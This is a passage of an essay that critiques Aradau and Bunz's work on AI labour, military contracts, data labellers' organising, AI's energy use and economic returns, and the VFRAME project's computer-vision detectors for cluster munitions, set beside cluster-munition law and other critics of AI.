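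Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its Maven contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Microsoft kept the headset contract, and its chief executive defended working for the army.

Aradau and Bunz don't mention the best evidence for their essay's contrast. In February 2019, Lee Fang reported in *The Intercept* that Google had used a crowdwork company, Figure Eight, to label images for Maven. Some of the company's workers earned as little as a dollar an hour, and they apparently didn't know what the labels were for. In the famous protest against Maven, thousands of engineers could refuse to help with drone warfare because they had found out about it and would be hard to replace. The labellers, whom few people know about, had neither advantage.

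Employees' influence over military contracts has since been uneven. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. At Microsoft, the group No Azure for Apartheid protested for months against the company's contracts with the Israeli military, and Microsoft fired several participants. In September 2025 the company cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, but it cited evidence from the *Guardian* and its partners, which had reported that Israeli intelligence stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use AI for mass domestic surveillance and for killing without human oversight. OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement respected both limits.

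### Riot, strike or union

Aradau and Bunz present two views of what scattered microworkers might do. Jones treats their fragmentation as a weakness and fears that "the wretched and the precarious", if nobody organises them, will follow reactionary movements or riot occasionally at the edges of the system. Verónica Gago, an Argentine theorist who took part in the feminist strikes of the late 2010s, is more hopeful. Those strikes included housework, care and informal jobs, so people without an employer could join, and withdrawing the work made others notice it. Gago thinks organisers can start from the differences between workers, including how severely each is exploited, and build a strike out of them.

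Most of the visible action in 2025 and 2026 looks more like ordinary trade unionism than either. Kenyan data workers founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, and that April, content moderators' unions from several countries formed an alliance in Nairobi. In the United States, workers sued the labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, saying they had been wrongly classed as contractors and underpaid. In a report on data workers in Asia and Africa, the German development agency GIZ (2026) recommended binding international standards and ways for workers to be heard collectively.

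These cases may be unrepresentative. Many of the organisers had worked in the same building or for the same contractor, which is how unions have usually started. A person labelling images alone at home in Cairo has no shared workplace in which to meet colleagues. If that person turned to a reactionary party, no reporter would cover it as a story about AI, so Jones's fear remains mostly untested. Gago's strike is difficult in practice because a labeller who logs off in protest looks the same on the platform as one who has finished for the day, and someone else picks up the task.

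On 12 June 2026, the International Labour Conference adopted the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online work as well as driving and delivery, and generally applies to the self-employed too. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, considers this breadth central to the convention's significance. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and could be expected to favour the convention, but its text supports this reading.

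Its effect on pay would be smaller. Suppose a self-employed labeller on a platform earns 20 rupees per accepted image. Under Article 10, states must ensure that platforms pay what they owe in full and on time, but a contract may allow them to pay nothing for a rejected image. Only employees are guaranteed the minimum wage, and states need only "give consideration" to extending it. The labeller could ask for a review if an automated system withheld money due or closed the account. Article 9 may matter more, because it requires states to classify workers mainly by the facts of the job, which is what the American plaintiffs are asking courts to do.

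Article 20 requires adequate protection for refugees during recruitment and work, but no article requires payment companies to serve them. Article 8 encourages the registration of self-employed workers, which could become another obstacle for people without papers. The convention takes effect twelve months after two countries ratify it. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency, notes that it binds only countries that have ratified it. The United States voted against it, according to the law firm Littler.

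As models improved, developers wanted fewer people to draw boxes around objects and more to judge answers in chemistry or law. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 general annotators while planning to hire many more specialists, *Business Insider* reported. Mercor, which recruits experts to train models, said that autumn that it paid them over $85 an hour on average. But annotators for *MRMR* (2025), an academic test of image and text search, earned a base rate of $7 an hour for work in their own fields of study. Qualifications do not guarantee job security either. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated Google's AI answers, many with advanced degrees, during a dispute over pay and conditions.

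"Underpaid" no longer describes all of these people, but the Marxist definition still fits anyone whose work earns a company more than it costs. Expertise also gives workers some of the bargaining power that Google's engineers had in 2018. Synthetic data weakens the bargaining power of ordinary labellers. Developers now use models to generate training examples, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the answers without a person labelling each one. Labellers have less power to strike when their employers are already trying to replace them. This adds urgency to Jones's worry about people whom the economy doesn't need, though so far they have gone to court rather than rioted.

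### AI as a service

Aradau and Bunz think that the way companies sell AI also helps to hide its workers. Under "AI as a service", customers rent a model over the internet and pay for what they use, as they would for electricity. Aradau and Bunz object that the friendly word "service" obscures both microwork and the low-paid service labour that women and racial minorities have long done. They draw on Nick Srnicek, a political economist who argues that large technology companies want AI to become a utility. A company can earn money by selling finished AI or by renting out the tools and computers that others use to build their own, so it doesn't need to invent the best model itself.

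This has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic, which built some of the strongest models, depend on computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which together had over 60% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025. Developers have released strong models that anyone can download, but running a large one still takes expensive chips, which most users rent. The essay's other measure of power, patents, has proved a poor guide, since IBM held the most, over 5,538, and has not come to dominate AI. The platforms that supply workers are concentrated too. The United States and China took an estimated 70% of digital labour platforms' revenue in 2019, according to eTrade for all's *Rapid growth of digital economy calls for coherent policy response*, although that includes taxi and delivery apps.

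Training large models also uses a lot of energy. Aradau and Bunz give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters. (The essay's figure of 500 billion words of training text is too high. OpenAI used 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.) David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 120 American cars emit in a year. For the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, Meta estimated 8,930 tonnes, sixteen times as much, before counting its purchases of renewable energy. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so parameter counts are now a poor guide to energy use.

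The bigger change is that using models now matters as much as training them. Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3, in one of the most criticised training runs of its time, would answer about 5.4 billion prompts. That is about two days of ChatGPT use, based on the 2.5 billion prompts a day that OpenAI reported in mid-2025. Long tasks and video take far more electricity than a median prompt. Google also said that the energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, yet its data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. This is the optimisation dilemma that Aradau and Bunz expected when they wrote about research into "Green AI". The International Energy Agency estimated that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity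 in 2024.

### The McKinsey survey

Aradau and Bunz doubted that all this activity was making much money. Citing a 2021 survey of businesses by the consultancy McKinsey, they wrote that only 27% of respondents said AI contributed "up to 5%" of earnings before interest and taxes, which they considered not much. McKinsey had actually reported that 27% attributed *at least* 5% of these earnings to AI, up from 22% a year before.

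Once the misreading is corrected, the essay loses its main evidence that AI's economic impact was low in 2021. The correction doesn't prove that the impact was high, because executives were estimating their own returns and most still reported less than 5%. The critique of labour doesn't depend on this evidence and may even be stronger without it, because labellers have a better case for a raise if their work makes money for someone than if the profits are imaginary.

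The essay's mistaken sentence comes closer to describing 2025, when most businesses using AI had yet to see much of a return. In McKinsey's survey that year, 39% of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's earnings, and most of those put it below 5%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, since many more companies had adopted AI by then, including less committed ones. Suppliers, however, grew rapidly. AI was highly profitable for Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for it, and the company's revenue rose from about $27 billion in the financial year ending in January 2022 to about $216 billion in the one ending in January 2026.

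## VFRAME and the proposal for another politics of AI

Most of the AI that Aradau and Bunz criticise belongs to companies, police forces or armies. In the last part of *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?* they turn to VFRAME, which activists built for their own use to find banned munitions. Their hopes rest almost entirely on this one example. The artist and programmer Adam Harvey writes in *VFRAME* that he began the project in 2017 with researchers at the Syrian Archive, who wanted to know whether computer vision could search their collection. Mnemonic, the Berlin organisation that runs the archive, preserves videos from conflict zones for use in later struggles over accountability, and has also built archives from Yemen and Sudan.

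### Searching the Syrian archive

VFRAME first looked for the RBK-250, a Soviet-designed bomb casing that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some of these don't explode on landing and can kill people years later. The group wanted to show that attackers had used RBK-250s on civilians. Aradau and Bunz explain that the group couldn't search the footage by eye because it couldn't find or pay enough people trained to recognise illegal munitions, and because watching hours of such material can cause "vicarious trauma", psychological harm from witnessing other people's suffering.

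There were too few clear pictures of the bomb to train a detector in the usual way. The group ran an early model over thousands of videos, went through the results by hand and kept the best images. Collaborators and friends then drew exact boxes around the munition in each one, and the group used these images to test later models. For training, it relied mostly on synthetic data, placing 3D models of the bomb in simulated conflict zones and rendering thousands of photorealistic pictures.

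The first successful pilot took place in 2022, the year the essay came out. Harvey, Evans and LaPlace report in *VFRAME* that it found over 1,000 videos containing the RBK-250 among more than three million, or about 10 billion frames. They say the task would otherwise have been impossible, which is a slight exaggeration. At 25 to 30 frames a second, the archive would take roughly 100,000 hours to watch, or fifty years of full-time work. At microwork rates of about $2 an hour, that would cost about $200,000, plus training. A richer organisation could have paid for it, but badly paid people would have had to watch the worst of a war. Sparing them that is a better argument for the detector than the claim that the task was otherwise impossible.

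Harvey and colleagues don't say how many RBK-250 videos the pilot missed, or how many false alarms somebody had to discard. When an object is rare, false alarms can easily outnumber the real finds. The pilot found the bomb in about one video in 3,000. If a detector wrongly flagged just 1% of the other videos, reviewers would have to pick 1,000 real finds out of 31,000 alerts.

### The 9N235 detector

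VFRAME published much fuller results for its next detector in *Computer Vision Detection of Explosive Ordnance* (2023), which Harvey wrote with Emile LeBrun of Tech 4 Tracing, a non-profit that applies new technology to arms control. They taught a program to recognise the 9N235 and the nearly identical 9N210, submunitions that rockets have scattered across Ukraine. Only a few hundred photographs of the submunition were online, many of them duplicates.

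In early spring 2022, both teams visited a European armed forces bomb disposal centre that could give them safe access to a real submunition without its explosives. They set it on an automated turntable and took about 200 photographs. Photogrammetry software compared the overlapping views to work out the object's shape and surface, and produced a 3D model accurate to less than a millimetre. From this model they rendered over 10,000 training images with different lighting, dirt, damage and camera lenses. The program that composed each scene also recorded where the submunition was, so nobody had to draw boxes around it, although people still reviewed every image.

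Harvey and LeBrun had learned that a detector trained on rendered images scores misleadingly high when tested only on other rendered images, because both sets share the same artificial textures. They therefore 3D-printed plastic replicas, covered some in mud and photographed them outdoors. Replicas are also safer to handle than real munitions. VFRAME had earlier used military guides and videos to reconstruct the shape of the AO-2.5RT, a munition from the Syrian war, without access to a real one. Harvey (2022), in *3D Printed Training Data*, calls such images "fake but not untrue", since a neural network needs only the right visual features.

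The final test contained 2,099 examples of the submunition. The detector found 2,076 of them, missed 23 and raised 63 false alarms. Developers usually summarise such results with three numbers:

- Precision, the share of alerts that were right: 2,076 ÷ (2,076 + 63) = 97.1%.
- Recall, the share of submunitions found: 2,076 ÷ (2,076 + 23) = 98.9%.
- F1, which combines the two and is low if either is low: 2 × 0.971 × 0.989 ÷ (0.971 + 0.989) = 0.98.

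These scores are excellent, but they come mostly from pictures that the developers or their partners had staged. Only 44 of the 2,099 examples came from social media, which is where investigators would be searching. If all 23 misses had been among those 44, the detector would have found fewer than half of them, and overall recall would still be 98.9%. Another 606 examples came from images showing only replicas. If the developers printed the replicas from the same scan they used for the training images, the detector had an advantage there too.

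Harvey and LeBrun warn that their figures are "entirely dependent on the quality of a test dataset that is not transparently disclosed", and that without shared benchmarks developers can too easily exaggerate their success. They keep the images private because field photographs could reveal sensitive locations and realistic fakes could feed disinformation. They propose a committee of several organisations to certify test sets. Until one exists, outsiders can't check VFRAME's best-known result, even though its software is open source.

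### Whose labour, and whose interests?

Aradau and Bunz call VFRAME "subversive technics", where "technics" is Marcuse's word for the tools themselves. VFRAME's tools are subversive because of their dataset. A computer can detect only what someone has given it examples of, and companies have little commercial reason to collect examples of cluster bombs. By making their own data, activists can expose what "ruling interests would have preferred to remain hidden". Aradau and Bunz also admire how the group's members label data together, outside the technology companies, which makes visible the labour that commercial AI conceals.

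The part about data holds up well, but the part about labour was already becoming out of date, because synthetic data removes much of the work that Aradau and Bunz praise. Friends drew boxes for the RBK-250, but software drew them for the 10,000 training images of the 9N235. Harvey and LeBrun list labour exploitation among the problems with sending images abroad for annotation, and count automatic labelling as part of the solution. Their solution reduces the need for labellers, whereas Aradau and Bunz hoped that labellers would organise. Some collective work remains, since people have to photograph replicas and presumably label the real photographs used for testing. But this is skilled work for a small team and offers little to someone in Nairobi who labels images for a living.

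VFRAME is also less separate from technology companies than the essay suggests. The 9N235 detector uses YOLOv5, an open-source program from the company Ultralytics. In The New Institute's interview *From Syria to Ukraine*, Harvey welcomes such software and says one of the best things large companies can do is keep publishing it. Harvey adds that the same code library can be used for interactive games or drone attacks, with no technical difference. In another interview, *Counter(media) Intelligence and Visioning*, Harvey and Smith discuss face detection, which Harvey has used to protect people's privacy by automatically blurring their faces.

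These remarks support Marcuse's claim that technics can serve opposite political ends, but they make it harder to call technics themselves subversive. If the library is the same in both cases, the politics must come from the data, the people who receive the results and what they do with them. Aradau and Bunz could accept that, since they write about "the much more real politics of datasets". But they would have to give up Marcuse's other claim, that domination enters the construction of machines, at least for general code libraries.

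VFRAME has also had state support. Harvey and colleagues list funding from Germany's research ministry, through its Prototype Fund, and from SIDA, the Swedish government's aid agency. The European Commission supported the next phase of the 9N235 work, and an army provided the submunition. It suits European governments to have Syrian and Russian bombs investigated, though this doesn't make the evidence false. Investigating munitions supplied by an ally would be a harder test. The United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, and German broadcasters reported the next year that some had come from an American depot in Germany, which has banned these weapons. The 9N235 detector doesn't apply only to Russian attacks, since Russia and Ukraine both have rockets that carry the submunition.

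The essay's second example illustrates that accepting an institution's money doesn't always shield it from criticism. Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, trained a program to find the Triple-Chaser, a tear gas grenade made by a subsidiary of the Safariland Group. Safariland's owner, Warren Kanders, was then vice chair of the board of the Whitney Museum in New York. The museum had commissioned the work for its 2019 Biennial, and the group made it in solidarity with staff who had been protesting against Kanders for months, according to the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco's *Uncanny Valley*.

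The method closely resembles VFRAME's. Forensic Architecture's *Computer Vision in Triple Chaser* (2018) explains that the group used the Unreal engine, software for making video games, to render thousands of images, with coloured masks marking the grenade in each. The group also gave some projectiles wildly unrealistic surfaces so that the program would learn their shape and edges. The Whitney Museum's *Whitney Biennial 2019* (2019) says that the program located uses of the grenade across the Americas, the Middle East and North Africa. Kanders resigned in July 2019, after several artists, including Forensic Architecture, had asked to withdraw their work. The protests and withdrawals probably mattered more to his resignation than the detector did, though the detector gave the protesters a good deal of evidence to cite.

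VFRAME has moved closer to governments since then. Harvey is now chief technologist at Tech 4 Tracing. According to Harvey's website, work there from 2023 to 2026 included delivering printable replicas and detection software to Ukraine's State Emergency Service. Tech 4 Tracing also coordinates a European Union project to produce 100 detectors for phones and drones. According to the EU Global Threats programme's *AAAM2*, its second phase will expand through partnerships with law enforcement and counter-terrorism bodies. The programme aimed to have at least three authorities and five humanitarian or human rights groups using the tools by June 2026.

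This work may well save more lives than searching an archive. It is hard to call it counter-power, though, when its users include the police. The optimisation dilemma from face recognition applies only weakly, because a better detector of unexploded bombs gives nobody much power over passers-by. But the project also plans to identify small-calibre ammunition and illicit arms, and in those cases the people carrying them become the target.

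### Evidence and the treaty

Aradau and Bunz distrust the line the German scientists wanted to draw around autonomous weapons, but VFRAME's evidence gets much of its force from a similar legal line. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008 and in force since 2010, prohibits all use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. Without this ban, a video of an RBK-250 would still show a terrible weapon, but lawyers would have to argue about how someone had used it before calling it illegal.

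The negotiators drew this line partly with their own interests in mind. They exempted munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs over four kilograms, can single out a target, and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. This exempts a German artillery shell, the SMArt 155. The line can still be useful to activists. The treaty came about because Norway took the talks out of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the consensus forum in which a few governments have held up rules on autonomous weapons.

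The ban on cluster bombs has limited reach because Syria, Russia, Ukraine and the United States have not joined it. Harvey and LeBrun point out that the rule against indiscriminate attacks still binds Russia and Ukraine. They cite Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions, but the rule for wars between states is in Protocol I. The ban also seems to embarrass some governments that never accepted it. In October 2012, Syria's army denied even possessing cluster bombs, a claim that a thousand videos could disprove.

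The Convention on Cluster Munitions now has 112 parties and 12 further signatories. Vanuatu became the newest party on 1 March 2026, as the convention's *Third Review Conference Presidency Welcomes Vanuatu to the CCM* announced. A year earlier, Lithuania had become the first country to leave. There is no confirmed case of a party using cluster munitions since joining, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026). Outside the treaty, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them in the latest reporting period. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, and 87% of the casualties were civilians. The parties held a review conference in Laos in September 2026 and have a new five-year action plan, which CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum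 on climate and environment* (2026) praises for its attention to environmental damage.

People have abundant evidence about cluster munitions, yet armies keep using them. Tazzioli and Lorenzini (2020), in *Critique without ontology*, had already made a similar argument about migration in the same journal. The UN Refugee Agency estimated that six people a day died trying to cross the Mediterranean in 2018. Researchers and journalists documented how European states broke international law, yet support for Matteo Salvini's anti-immigration party in Italy kept rising. Tazzioli and Lorenzini conclude that producing evidence can be useful but is "clearly insufficient" as a strategy. They argue that people don't accept a political conclusion merely because the facts support it, and that there is often no impartial third party to act on the facts. They want critics to help create new collective subjects,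 for example through alliances between migrants and European citizens.

Aradau and Bunz acknowledge this criticism and reply that they are more interested in VFRAME's collective organisation and labour. The reply would be stronger if the labour were still as collective as in the RBK-250 project. A better defence is that evidence is worth storing until some institution will hear it. In January 2022, a court in Koblenz, Germany, sentenced the former Syrian intelligence officer Anwar Raslan to life in prison for crimes against humanity, after examining photographs of dead prisoners that a defector had smuggled out years before. VFRAME's finds are suited to such a case because judges could look at the video without needing to trust the program that found it. Harvey and LeBrun treat admissibility in court as a standard that the technology has yet to meet in practice.

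### Refusing, regulating or rebuilding AI

The essay does not seem to have drawn any published reply, but its proposal can be compared with the case for refusal in *Resisting AI*, also from 2022, by Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths. McQuillan argues that machine learning sorts and ranks people by correlation, and that institutions short of money will use it to decide whom to exclude. McQuillan thinks neither ethical guidelines nor better data would change this, and wants councils of workers and local people to block such systems and take over the decisions. The argument is persuasive about welfare and policing. It is less persuasive about VFRAME, which sorts pictures of bombs, because a blanket refusal would have left most of the Syrian archive unwatched.

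Aradau and Bunz are closer to Helen Hester, whose *Xenofeminism* (2018) they cite for the view that technical practice is "one potential sphere of activist intervention". One of Hester's examples is the Del-Em, a device that American feminists assembled in 1971 from a jar, tubing and a syringe so that women could perform menstrual extraction, including early abortions, without a doctor. These feminists could take over the technique because the parts were cheap and they could teach one another to use the device safely.

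VFRAME's detector is nearly as accessible. The full version processes 43 frames a second on one high-end graphics card. At that rate, one card would need over seven years to process all 10 billion frames of the Syrian archive, but a small group could skip most frames or borrow more cards. Large language models take far more computing power to train. Meta reported that training the biggest version of Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million hours of processor time, or about 3,500 years on one chip. No group of friends could do that, however well organised. They could download the finished model and adapt it for a tiny fraction of the cost, as Harvey recommends doing with corporate software. But they would inherit its training data and depend on companies continuing to release such models.

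Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, has long doubted that tinkering can free people from this kind of dependence. In a 2014 *New Yorker* essay on hobbyist "makers", he argued that better tools could not replace political reform. In his 2024 essay *The AI We Deserve*, he asks what AI might have become without the American military's Cold War priorities. He describes a small Boston laboratory of the late 1960s whose members wanted responsive machines that would help people discover new purposes, while the military wanted machines that carried out fixed tasks efficiently. For Morozov, a public alternative would need different aims as well as a different owner.

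Public institutions have at least shown that they can train large models. BLOOM, released two months after Aradau and Bunz's essay, has 176 billion parameters. More than 1,000 researchers contributed to it, and they trained it on a French state supercomputer with a computing grant worth about €3 million. Swiss universities released another open model, Apertus, in 2025. Neither matched the best commercial models of its time. Both produce text in much the same way as those models, so they are a better answer to the question of ownership than to Morozov's question about purpose.
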